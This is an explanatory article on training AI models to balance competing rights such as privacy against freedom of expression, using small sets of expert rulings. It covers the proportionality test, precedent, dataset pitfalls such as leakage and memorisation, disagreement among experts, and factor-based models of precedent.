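# Training AI to balance competing rights from a small set of expert decisions

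## What balancing rights involves and what a model would learn

Balancing rights means deciding which of two legitimate rights or interests prevails on the facts of a case. Judges do this when a newspaper's freedom to publish conflicts with someone's privacy, and so do search engines, social media companies and the bodies that hear appeals against them. These disputes far outnumber the experts available to settle them, which raises the question of whether an AI model could learn to balance rights from existing expert rulings, which may number a few dozen or a few thousand.

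In an invented case, a court fined a plumber in 2006 for taking deposits on boilers he never fitted. He paid the fine, repaid the customers and has stayed out of trouble since. The local paper's report still comes up first when anyone searches for his name, and he asks the search engine to drop the link. He has a fair claim to be left alone about something he did twenty years ago. But he still works as a plumber, and a customer about to pay him a deposit might well want to read the report.

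Balancing rights means weighing the relevant features of a case, called factors, against each other. The age of the report counts in the plumber's favour, and his current trade counts against him. The weight of each factor depends on the others. Twenty years counts for more if he now drives a bus than if he is still taking deposits, and the answer might change if he were standing for the town council. Under a fixed rule such as "remove reports of minor offences after ten years", a clerk would need only the date and the offence, and would remove the link.

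European courts decide by the circumstances of each case because privacy and freedom of expression have equal weight in principle, as Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2018). *Right to be forgotten* (2025), by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, summarises two rulings on reports of past crimes in online archives that came out differently because the circumstances differed. In *Hurbain v. Belgium*, a publisher objected to an order to anonymise the online copy of a 1994 article that named the driver responsible for a fatal crash. The European Court of Human Rights, which sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against states, accepted the order because the driver was not well known, the article had no topical or historical interest, and its free availability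 had given him a "virtual criminal record". In *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany*, two people convicted of murdering a well-known actor wanted their names removed from press archives. They lost because the reports still contributed to a public debate and the pair had approached the media after their conviction.

### The proportionality test

Courts structure the weighing with the proportionality test. They ask in turn whether an interference with a right is lawful, whether it serves a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) goes through these questions for freedom of expression. Suppose a regulator orders the search engine to drop the link to the plumber's story. The order interferes with the freedom to spread and receive information, so it needs a justification.

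The order must first be lawful, meaning that it has a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee how that law will apply to them. In a case over a mobile app for sharing photographs of ballot papers, Hungary lost on this ground alone because the effect of its rules was too uncertain. In the plumber's case, data protection law provides the basis.

Next, the order has to pursue one of the aims on a closed list in the Convention, such as national security or the prevention of crime. The list also includes protecting "the reputation or rights of others", which is the aim states rely on most in expression cases. Protecting the plumber's privacy clearly falls under that aim.

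The next step is to test for necessity. *The Principle of Proportionality*, by the British Institute of Human Rights, describes this as identifying the available options and choosing the one that restricts people's rights least. The Strasbourg standard is less precise. An interference must meet a "pressing social need", which is a weaker requirement than "indispensable" but a stricter one than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". Judges consider whether a milder measure would have worked, how severe the sanction was, and whether the national authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons, in light of the whole case.

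This step leaves the most room for judgment. A lawyer can usually look up whether a statute covers the order and whether the aim is on the list, but no table gives the number of years that offsets a given risk to the plumber's next customer. Experienced judges reached opposite results on the same facts in the *Axel Springer* case, which Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius work through. In 2004 the German newspaper *Bild* reported on its front page that a television actor had been arrested at the Munich beer festival with 0.23 grams of cocaine. German courts saw no public interest in the story, prohibited further publication and imposed a penalty. In Strasbourg both sides accepted that the ban was lawful and had a legitimate aim, so the court had to decide only whether it was necessary. It found for the publisher because the arrest took place in public, the actor had talked about his private life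 in interviews, and the information came from the police.

Judging necessity also involves choosing a measure, not just answering yes or no. An archive can delete an article, remove a name, hide the page from search engines or add a correction. In *Węgrzynowski and Smolczewski v. Poland*, a lawyer demanded the complete removal of a defamatory article and lost, partly because he had not sought a milder remedy, such as a note pointing to the judgments in his favour.

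Courts vary the test. Germany's Constitutional Court splits the last step into three questions. When it reviewed a duty to print health warnings on tobacco, it considered whether the warnings could serve their aim, whether anything less intrusive would work as well, and only then whether the burden was reasonable. When two Convention rights of equal status conflict, the European Court of Human Rights weighs them directly against a list of criteria. Some scholars would not call that proportionality, a term they would reserve for the review of laws and other state measures. Under the direct method, the outcome should not depend on whether the person in the article or its publisher brought the complaint, and a model's builders could check whether its decisions meet this requirement.

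The Strasbourg court also leaves national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. McBride (2021), in *The Doctrines and Methodology of Interpretation*, describes it as a degree of deference to authorities that are better placed to judge local needs, and it applies only to rights that are not absolute. If a national court has weighed the case under the right criteria, the Strasbourg judges want strong reasons before they replace its view with their own. A finding of "no violation" therefore means that the balance was acceptable, though another balance might have been acceptable too.

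### How past decisions guide later ones

A precedent is a past decision that guides or constrains a later one. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of authority a precedent can have. It has theoretical authority if there is good reason to believe that the earlier court got the law right, and a later decider then consults it as they would a knowledgeable colleague. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law, in which case later courts must follow it even when they think it is wrong. Binding precedents have practical authority, so once a court finds that one applies, its outcome determines the new decision. Higher courts in England and the United States bind lower ones in this way, though a lower court can avoid following a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts.

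Other courts and bodies are less strictly bound by their earlier decisions. Precedents never bind French courts, according to the comparative studies that *Legal Reasoning* cites, and German courts do not treat them as a source of law separate from statute and custom. In practice, though, judges on the continent follow them most of the time. The Strasbourg court said in a 1990 judgment, quoted by McBride, that its earlier judgments do not bind it but that it usually follows them for the sake of legal certainty. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), the body that reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, earlier rulings are "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar.

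A model's builders need to know whether precedent is binding or only something deciders consult. If it is binding, a model that disregards an applicable case has made an error, even if its answer is sensible. Otherwise past rulings are evidence, and it is a mistake to copy an old one when there is a good new reason to decide differently.

### Three settings

A content moderation appeal begins when someone objects to a platform's decision to remove a post or leave it up. The platform decides first, and an outside body such as the Oversight Board may then review the result, weighing expression against safety, privacy and dignity. A mistake can silence a speaker or leave a threat in public view.

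Cases like the plumber's are delisting requests, which in Europe go back to the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment. The search engine first weighs the person's privacy against the public's access to information, and a regulator or court can overrule its decision. Wrongly refusing a request can affect every job application the person makes. Wrongful removals are hard to notice because searchers don't know that a link is missing.

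Asylum triage means sorting claims for protection, for example into faster and slower tracks, while officials determine whether each applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. Government caseworkers usually do the sorting, and they must balance the applicant's need for a careful hearing against the state's interest in controlling its borders and clearing its backlog. An error can lead to an applicant's death. The ban on torture is absolute, so no public interest can outweigh a real risk of it.

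### What the model works with

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue the text it receives. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. What it has learned is stored as numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters. The text a user gives it is called a prompt. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a study of Indian court cases, includes some typical prompts, such as an instruction to analyse the facts and predict whether the outcome will be favourable (1) or unfavourable (0). Another prompt adds an instruction to justify the prediction by extracting key sentences from the case.

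Suppose a regulator has a precedent set of 300 past rulings on requests like the plumber's. The model can draw on them in two main ways. With retrieval, a search program finds the handful most relevant to the new request, perhaps those about tradespeople with old convictions, and adds them to the prompt beside the plumber's facts, leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the rulings, changing its parameters so that it tends to decide as the regulator would even without a past ruling in the prompt. Either way, the regulator should keep some rulings back, say 60 of the 300, only for testing. A good result on one of these held-out cases is better evidence of the model's ability than a good result on a ruling it could simply have repeated.

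### Predicting, deciding and explaining

People who build such systems may want a prediction of what the experts will decide, a good decision, or an accurate explanation of why the model decided as it did. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights covers six Strasbourg rulings on the right to be forgotten, and in all six the court found no violation. A program that always answered "no violation" would be right about all six. But privacy had prevailed in three of those disputes and the publisher in the other three, so the program would not help decide the plumber's case. In *Axel Springer*, a model that predicted the German courts perfectly would have banned the story, and Strasbourg would have found a breach. Deciding well therefore requires some standard beyond agreement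 with whichever experts supplied the examples.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which picks out the factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision is right. *European Court of Human Right Open Data project* (2018) describes a program that reaches its predictions in a fairly clear way but cannot give a satisfying legal justification for them. Present-day language models tend to have the opposite problem. They write fluent justifications, but it is hard to know how they reached their decisions. Their stated reasons may be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful (an accurate account of what produced the decision). For example, a model might turn the plumber down because most tradespeople in its precedent set lost, but then justify the decision by the need to protect consumers.

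There is some direct evidence that a model's accuracy on held-out cases does not reliably show whether it reasons as a judge would. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) trained several models to predict outcomes and compared the precedents they used with those a human judge used. The models' F1 score, a common measure of predictive accuracy, was a poor guide to how closely their use of precedent matched the judge's.

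In this area of law, a decision's validity depends partly on the reasons given for it. The European Court of Human Rights will find a breach of freedom of expression where national courts failed to give relevant and sufficient reasons, and in *Tőkés v. Romania* it held that a light sanction could not make up for the lack of such reasons.

### Why expert rulings are few

The *Hurbain* complaint dates from 2016 and the final judgment from July 2023, 29 years after the crash. Few disputes justify that much effort. Most that reach a court are about who did what, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and so create no precedent.

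The Oversight Board is quicker but still labour-intensive. Under its 2023 charter it has between eleven and forty members. A panel hears each standard case, staff coordinate outside research, and the decision normally goes to the whole board, where a majority can send it to a new panel. Members and staff are all paid. There are far more disputes than the board could hear this way. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes with platforms at that one appeal body in the year to March 2026.

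Confidentiality further reduces the number of expert decisions available. The Oversight Board publishes its decisions subject to privacy restrictions. Search engines settle most delisting requests internally and publish few of their reasons. Asylum files often stay closed because disclosure could endanger the applicant or family left behind.

The rulings that do become public are also unrepresentative. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a committee sets the criteria for choosing cases, and the bylaws give importance and precedential impact as examples. A model trained on these rulings would see many landmark disputes and very few ordinary ones.

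## Assembling expert decisions and handling disagreement among experts

Because published rulings are unrepresentative, a regulator building a model for requests like the plumber's would probably start with its own files. It would have to choose which decisions to include, record what happened in each, code the factors and hold some cases back for testing. These choices determine what the model can learn and how far anyone can trust its test results.

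### Choosing the decisions

Many disputes end before an expert decides them. *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the UK Employment Tribunal's decisions do not represent all employment disputes, because conciliation settles some before the tribunal hears them. A regulator's files have a similar gap. If a search engine removes a link when a plumber first asks, he has no reason to complain to the regulator, so the case never enters its files.

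Other cases reach the experts but end without a ruling on the merits. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) examines asylum applications filed in the US immigration courts between 2007 and 2014. Judges granted 29.6% and denied 10.3%. Applicants abandoned or withdrew another 24%, and the rest ended in some other way. The grant rate is therefore 74% if builders keep only the grants and denials, but 30% if they keep every application. Builders need only the grants and denials to train a model to judge the merits, but they need every outcome to train one to forecast how an application will end.

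Builders also need to know how the experts reached their decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of decisions by Reddit moderators. It excluded decisions made after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case language models had changed how moderators worked. If a regulator's staff now draft rulings with a model's help, an AI trained on those rulings could learn the model's opinions instead of the experts'.

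### Recording and coding them

A useful record of an expert decision lists the facts, the outcome, the reasons and any dissent separately, and includes the date and the name of whoever decided. The facts should be limited to those available before the decision.

A single yes or no can't always record the outcome of a case. The Employment Tribunal may decide a dispute in stages and leave several documents, as Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) explain in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*. One judgment can also settle several claims, so a worker may win on unpaid wages but lose on discrimination. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore split 13,253 tribunal judgments into 33,158 claims in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*.

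Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, worked with two employment law scholars to define 11 types of outcome. These separate rulings on the merits from technical ones, such as dismissing a late claim. The regulator should make the same distinction. If it refused a request because the man never proved his identity, it did not weigh his privacy against anything, and a model trained on that refusal will wrongly learn that his privacy was outweighed.

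Dissents help people building a precedent set identify close cases. According to Xie and colleagues, Employment Tribunal decisions contain no dissents, so a set built from them would not show which cases the tribunal found difficult.

Coding factors means turning facts into entries that a program can compare across cases. Sometimes the law lists the factors. The French Civil Code, for example, lists factors a judge may consider in custody disputes, including earlier arrangements, the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but assigns them no weights. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used a language model to extract features from about 10,000 custody cases, then trained conventional prediction programs on those features.

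In the plumber's case, a coder should enter "20 years since the fine" rather than "old conviction", because calling it old already favours him. Missing facts need their own code, because a file that does not mention someone's trade is different from one showing that he has retired.

### Splitting the cases by date

A deployed model decides cases that arrive after its training, so the held-out cases should be the latest ones. A regulator with 300 rulings would train on the oldest 240 and test on the newest 60. It should also keep related decisions in the same set. Watson and colleagues put all the claims from one judgment on the same side of their split, because otherwise a model could be trained on some claims from a dispute and tested on the rest.

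US asylum decisions show how a random split between training and test cases can hide a large change in how judges decide. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), from a research group that analyses federal records, puts the share of applications granted at over 50% earlier in President Biden's term, 32% at its end and 5.5% in June 2026. Part of the change comes from new judges, but of 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. If a random split put cases from every year into both training and testing, the overall score would obscure this shift. A model trained on the earlier years and tested on 2026 alone would grant asylum far more often than the judges did, which would reflect a change in the courts and not necessarily a mistake about the law.

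Builders must also choose whether to group cases by filing date or ruling date. Rulings from a single year include difficult cases that began long before and easy ones that began a few months earlier, so Auerbach and Sobel grouped applications by filing date. With this method, the most recent groups are incomplete because only the quick cases have finished. The average wait for an asylum hearing in the United States now exceeds four years.

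### Four faults and how they show

Published rulings tend to overrepresent landmark disputes. Builders can detect this by comparing the precedent set with a random sample of incoming requests. If the subjects or outcomes differ, the model's score on published cases is weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary ones. Alipour and colleagues could study only communities that had volunteered to publish their moderation logs, and most of those communities were political or controversial, so the results may not hold for others, such as a gardening forum.

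Another fault is leakage, where the model's input contains information about the answer. Judges usually write up the facts after they have decided, so a model could pick the winner from the tone. For example, a judge who ruled for the plumber might describe "a single fine in 2006", while one who ruled against him might describe "a tradesman who took money from customers".

Watson and colleagues gave several programs a short summary of each case and a description of the claim, and asked them to predict whether the worker won, lost or got some other result. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the scores for each outcome, so rare outcomes counted as much as common ones. The best program scored about 62 out of 100, while law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 with the same information.

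Reviewers then found language that hinted at the result in 26% of the test claims, although the instructions for writing the summaries prohibited stating the outcome. Nearly all the trained programs scored higher on these claims than on the rest. A program given only 200 suspect three-word phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56, still higher than the students' score. But when the researchers deleted those phrases and retrained their best simple program, its score fell only from 62.3 to 61.6.

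The small drop shows that the program did not rely on those phrases, but leakage can also come from the choice of facts. If a judge leaves out that the plumber repaid his customers, no list of phrases will reveal the omission. The list was also rough, since a law professor and a PhD candidate who checked 30 of the phrases agreed on only 73% of them. A better remedy is to use documents written before the decision, which the regulator has in its files. Performance dropped when researchers did this with Strasbourg cases, though Watson and colleagues note that early documents may also lack facts that later matter.

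Even without leakage, a model can score well simply because one outcome is much more common. A program that denied every US asylum application in June 2026 would have been right 94% of the time. Comparing a model with this majority baseline reveals the problem, as does macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each outcome. The program's F1 score would be 0.97 on denials and zero on grants, for an average of about 0.48.

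The fourth fault is memorisation. Many rulings are public, so the test case may have been in a language model's original training data, and the model may recall the outcome instead of working it out. The data may also include later commentary on the case, a problem Watson and colleagues call lookahead bias. A sign of memorisation is a higher score on rulings from before the model's training ended than on later ones, but the experts may also have changed over that period. Builders can check by testing a simple program trained only on the precedent set. If its score also falls on the later rulings, the experts have probably changed, but if only the language model's score falls, memorisation is the likelier cause.

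### How far experts agree

Even a perfectly assembled set would contain decisions that other experts would have made differently. The best-known evidence comes from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which analysed US asylum decisions at four levels, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. It compared decisions by officials in the same office on applicants of the same nationality. A clerk assigns cases at random within an office, so over many cases the officials should see similar applicants. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In one regional office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants and others approved as many as 68%.

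Such gaps have persisted. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (2025) reports a spread of 92.6 percentage points in asylum grant rates among 63 New York immigration judges.

Auerbach and Sobel accept that judges differ but argue that grant rates cannot show how often two judges would disagree about the same case. Two judges who each grant half of the same set of cases might agree on every one or on none. Comparing the highest and lowest rates is also a poor guide to typical judges. Even judges in the same building may see different kinds of cases if they serve in different years or one hears more claims from children.

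Auerbach and Sobel matched each of 92,218 applications with another judge who was holding hearings on the same day, and used the rest of the data to estimate how that judge would probably have decided. The result depends on how much evidence missing from the data, such as the applicant's testimony, would sway both judges in the same direction. If it had no such influence, two judges would agree 73% of the time. If it mattered as much as the recorded facts, such as nationality and filing date, they would agree 78% of the time. Without any assumption about that influence, agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 88%. Auerbach and Sobel conclude that earlier researchers exaggerated the courts' inconsistency.

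These figures are less reassuring than they look. The study counts an application as "not granted" whether a judge refused it or the applicant gave up, so some of the agreement concerns cases that no judge decided. Agreement by chance is also higher when one outcome is much more common. Two judges who granted asylum at random at the same rate g would agree with probability g² + (1 − g)². In West Los Angeles, where 8.8% of applications succeeded, they would agree 84% of the time, about as often as real judges there are estimated to agree. In New York, where 56% succeeded, random decisions would produce 51% agreement, and the estimate for real judges is only about 60%, assuming the missing evidence has no common effect.

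Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). The New York figures give a kappa of roughly 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Auerbach and Sobel reject kappa because two judges looking at the same case share its evidence, which makes chance an odd baseline. The comparison with chance is still useful to people building a model, because a program that refused everyone would have matched the West Los Angeles outcomes 91% of the time.

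Reddit moderators can reverse one another, so their actions show disagreement more directly. Alipour and colleagues examined 4.3 million actions in 24 communities and counted a case as disputed if different moderators took opposite actions on the same comment or post. About one in seven cases was disputed. Nearly half of these disputes involved an automated tool, and some were software errors. For example, one filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the first letters after "en" matched a banned term.

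The log probably understates human disagreement. Most comments received only one action, so an "undisputed" comment is often one that nobody else reviewed. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *Venire* that two earlier studies asked moderators to judge the same comments independently and found disagreement on 13% and 23% of them. The new judgments differed from what had happened on the site in 26% and 28% of cases.

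Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as correct. Moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days' more experience, which the researchers take as a sign of expertise, though it may only mean that senior moderators make the final decision. Language models had trouble with the disputed cases. The best one, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases where human moderators had not disagreed and 0.51, about chance, where they had.

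Sójka and colleagues tried to separate the merits of a case from the influence of the judge in 13,937 Employment Tribunal rulings. Their program learns a set of numbers for each judge and, for each type of outcome, a gate that controls how much those numbers affect the prediction. An early version scored 52.7 on macro-F1 with this mechanism and 49.6 without information about the judge. The researchers then kept the text of each test case fixed and swapped in 32 other judges, one at a time. The predicted probabilities shifted more in the most accurate version of the program than in a language model that received the judge's name in its prompt.

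The experiment shows that the judge's identity helps a program predict the outcome, but not how often two real judges would disagree, because the program may also have learned each judge's writing style from facts written after the decision. Zambrano's French custody study found a similar effect. Programs trained on one judge's rulings reached F1 scores of up to 93%, compared with 83% for a program trained on at least 20 times as many rulings from many judges. Some of that advantage could come from judges who are easy to predict because they nearly always choose the same parent.

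### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement limits the score that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose a request has two possible answers, one sounder than the other, and each of two experts independently picks the sounder one with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A perfect model always gives the sounder answer, so it would match each expert on only 90% of cases. A model that matched one expert on 97% of cases would have to be copying some of that expert's mistakes.

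The formula can also be used to estimate p from an observed agreement rate. The moderators who disagreed on 23% of comments agreed on 77%, which implies a p of about 0.87. If the assumptions hold, a model that matched one of them 87% of the time could be perfect, and in that case training it to match that moderator more often would make it worse.

The assumption that officials make errors independently is the most likely to fail. Suppose the regulator trains all its officials from one manual, and a mistake in it causes them to get the same 10 cases out of every 100 wrong. Any two officials agree 100% of the time, although each is still right only 90% of the time. A perfect model scores 90%, while a model that has learned the manual's mistake scores 100%, so the test ranks the worse model higher. Estimating the officials' accuracy from their agreement would also suggest that they never err.

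Agreement can also rise because the group of experts has changed. According to Documented's headline, the immigration judges dismissed in New York included those who granted asylum most often. Two judges picked from those who remain will probably agree more often, whether or not their decisions are sounder.

For some requests there may be no single best answer, a possibility the European Court of Human Rights allows for in its margin of appreciation doctrine. When the model and an expert disagree on such a request, the disagreement is not evidence that either is wrong.

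### Which answer the model should learn

If several experts have decided the same case, builders can train the model on the majority's answer. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97% of the time, so training on majority answers raises the accuracy the model can reach. Majority voting doesn't correct errors that all three experts share. It also discards the difference between a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one. Koshy and colleagues cite a feminist critique that majority labels can entrench the views of dominant social groups.

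Keeping the disagreement in the data avoids this loss. One method trains a model to predict each expert's answer separately. It requires a record of who made each decision but not several opinions on the same case, so it suits a regulator whose rulings each came from one official. Another method predicts only how likely the experts are to disagree, and it requires several opinions per case but no names. Either method could flag the plumber's request to the regulator as a close call, but someone would still have to choose whose answer counts.

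A panel can make that choice, but each case then needs several people. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool that predicts how each Reddit moderator would vote and recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split. In simulations on a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of the cases to panels achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where paid online workers applied a real Reddit rule, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to get similarly close.

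Those simulated panels only voted. In deliberation, members exchange reasons before they decide, so one who has overlooked the plumber's repayments can learn about them from a colleague. But a confident member can also talk the others into a mistake, and then their errors are no longer independent. For balancing rights, the regulator would do best to collect each member's private vote and reasons before the discussion and the panel's decision after it. The model can then learn from the panel's decision, and the private votes record which cases were close. A three-member panel takes at least three times as much expert time per ruling as a single expert, so the precedent set would be smaller.

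### Enlarging the set with invented cases

Developers who have too few expert rulings can have a language model write more cases. *GOLDCOIN* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American law on health information. The researchers took 269 clauses that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one, and had GPT-4 write a story to fit each clause. Each story had to specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information was about and the type of information. Filters removed stories that lacked one of these elements or no longer matched their clause. Two experts reviewed the 309 remaining stories and found the stated answer correct in 99% of them.

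The researchers trained four small language models on the stories and tested them on 107 real court cases. Mistral-7B's accuracy in judging whether the law allowed the disclosure rose from 50% to 76%, and Llama 2 13B's rose from 65% to 77%. Training on the text of the law alone was much less reliable and cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56% to 43%. After training on the stories, that model was right 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 60, which suggests that it still did badly on the rarer answer.

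In 2026, both Employment Tribunal studies used language models to label real cases instead. Watson and colleagues used one to extract the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 claims in the test set. This is a safer use of a model because the tribunal has already decided each claim, and the model only has to find the result in the judgment.

Balancing cases are harder to invent than GoldCoin's stories, where a clause supplied the answer. No clause settles whether a plumber's twenty-year-old fine should stay in the search results, and if a model invents both the facts and the ruling, the regulator only gets more of the model's own opinion. GoldCoin's stories may contain the same kind of leakage as judgments written after the event, because GPT-4 received the answer before it wrote the facts. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that each story rests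 on a single clause, whereas a real case may depend on several.

A more promising approach is to have the model invent cases and experts decide them. The experts could rule on the same plumber with a fine from five years ago, then with one from thirty years ago, and then on a bus driver with the same record. Real files rarely contain such close comparisons, and the rulings could not have been in any model's original training data. But the experts' time would still limit how many rulings the regulator could collect, and invented requests would not show how often each kind of dispute arises.

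## What past decisions require of the next one

Once a regulator has coded its rulings by factor, it can work out which new requests those rulings already settle. The theory for this comes from AI and law, a field in which researchers build computer models of legal reasoning.

### Comparing cases by their factors

The theory goes back to HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s for American trade secret disputes. HYPO compared a new dispute with stored cases using features that helped one side, such as whether the company had taken steps to protect its secret. It built an argument from the stored cases that had most in common with the new one, then gave the other side's reply and a rebuttal. The reply might point to a difference between the cases or cite one that had gone the other way. HYPO left the user to judge which side had the better argument. A later program, CATO,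 used simpler features that were either present or absent. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, credits these two programs with the theory's current way of representing cases by factors.

In *The Logic of Precedent*, the philosopher John Horty (2025) gives a book-length account of when past cases leave a court no choice. Mullins (2026) sets out Horty's two main models in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. Both models describe a case as the factors favoring each side plus an outcome. One of them, the reason model, also includes the reason the court gave.

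Suppose the regulator once ordered a search engine to delist a report of a man's conviction. Three factors favoured delisting: he was a private person, the matter was ten years old, and the conviction was spent, meaning the law no longer required him to disclose it for most purposes. One factor, the seriousness of the offence, favoured public access. The official wrote that the man won because he was a private person and the matter was old. Now suppose a second request is identical except that the conviction is not spent.

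Under the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if and only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. This means the new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. The second request lacks "conviction spent", which favoured the winner in the precedent, so the official may decide either way.

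The reason model replaces W with R, the factors in the stated reason, so the conditions are R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L. Under this model, the stated reason outranks all the losing side's factors in the precedent combined. The first ruling therefore ranked "private person and ten years old" above "serious offence". An official who wanted to refuse the second request could cite only the seriousness of the offence, which would reverse that ranking, so the reason model requires delisting.

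The choice between the models depends on how much the regulator trusts its written reasons. If officials choose their words carefully and expect colleagues to rely on them, the reason model makes better use of their work. If they paste in standard paragraphs, the result model is safer. It is also easier to apply to ordinary training data, which usually records features and an outcome but no reason, as van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*.

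Both models were designed for courts that must follow precedent. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, argues that factors are of limited use in continental legal systems, where disputes often turn on what a statute's words mean. Factors suit the balancing of privacy against access better than they suit most continental disputes. But past cases in those systems are mostly persuasive rather than binding, so a European regulator should probably let officials depart from a "forced" outcome only if they have a good explanation.

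### Distinguishing a precedent

A third request matches the second, except that the man still works in the trade in which he committed the offence. This new factor favours access and was absent from the first ruling. The official may therefore refuse the request on the ground that customers need to know, because ranking "same trade" above "private person and ten years old" does not contradict that ruling. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedent. The refusal must rely on the new factor, because the first ruling already ranked "private person and ten years old" above seriousness alone. The official may also follow the precedent and delist.

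Whichever way the official decides, the ruling adds to the ranking that later officials must respect. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons one decision at a time, rather than writing and amending rules.

Courts sometimes avoid a precedent in a more questionable way, by pointing to a fact of the earlier case that the new one lacks. Mullins imagines a court ruling that an airline discriminated against a passenger when it refused to carry a dog. The court's reason is that the dog was the passenger's assistance animal, but the dog also happened to be on a leash. A later court that does not want to protect unleashed dogs could reinterpret the ruling as applying only to assistance animals on a leash. The House of Lords similarly narrowed an old doctrine that made workers, not their employers, liable for injuring colleagues, by limiting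 the earlier cases to colleagues engaged in the same activity.

An official could use this move on the second delisting request by reinterpreting the first ruling as dependent on all three factors. The reason would then be the whole of W, and the reason model would require no more than the result model does. Mullins proves that the two models become the same if courts may reinterpret precedents this way without limit. Horty does not accept the practice as distinguishing, and Mullins would treat it as a limited form of overruling that needs its own justification. On that view, a regulator's office could let officials distinguish rulings freely but require a senior colleague's approval to narrow one.

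### How little a small set settles

If the regulator uses six factors for delisting and six for access, each either present or absent, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible cases. Suppose the winner in a precedent had three factors and the loser two. Under the result model, the precedent forces the outcome of every case that has the winner's three factors and no factors for the loser beyond those two. The winner's other three factors can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities, and so can the loser's two, which gives 2² = 4. The precedent therefore forces 8 × 4 = 32 cases, or 0.8% of the total. If the stated reason mentions only two of the winner's factors, the other four can vary, and the reason model forces 2⁴ × 2² = 64 cases.

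Adding precedents helps less than these figures suggest, because precedents for the same side overlap. There are 300 different cases with three factors for delisting and two against. If the regulator had decided all of them in favour of delisting, the result model would force delisting in the 924 cases (23% of the total) with at least three factors for it and at most two against.

Surprising rulings settle far more cases than predictable ones. If someone won delisting with a single factor against all six factors for access, the result model would require delisting in 2⁵ × 2⁶ = 2,048 cases, half of the total. A win with all six factors for delisting and none for access settles only that case. A regulator that asks experts to rule on invented cases would therefore learn more from close ones, although a mistake in a far-reaching ruling would also affect more cases.

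Real requests are not spread evenly over the 4,096 combinations, so a small set of decisions may settle a larger share of requests than of combinations. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the result model to data behind COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. They call a case a landmark if it sets a new precedent relative to the others, and they found that a fairly small number of landmarks forced the outcome of almost all the other cases. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray used 201 American rulings on whether police had grounds to prolong a traffic stop. A strict version of the result model gave an answer in about 69% of test cases.

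Recording an official's intermediate findings can also make a precedent apply to more cases. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty show that letting decisions on intermediate questions constrain later ones can settle cases that a flat list of factors leaves open. For example, an official might find that a retired shopkeeper has no role in public life and then rely on that finding to order delisting. The finding could guide the decision on a later request from another retired shopkeeper, even if the other facts differed.

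### When precedents conflict

The original reason model allows a decision only if the whole set of rulings remains consistent. If two rulings already contradict each other, no new decision can make the set consistent, so the model would allow no decision in any future case. Experts disagree often enough that a regulator should expect its set of rulings to contain contradictions.

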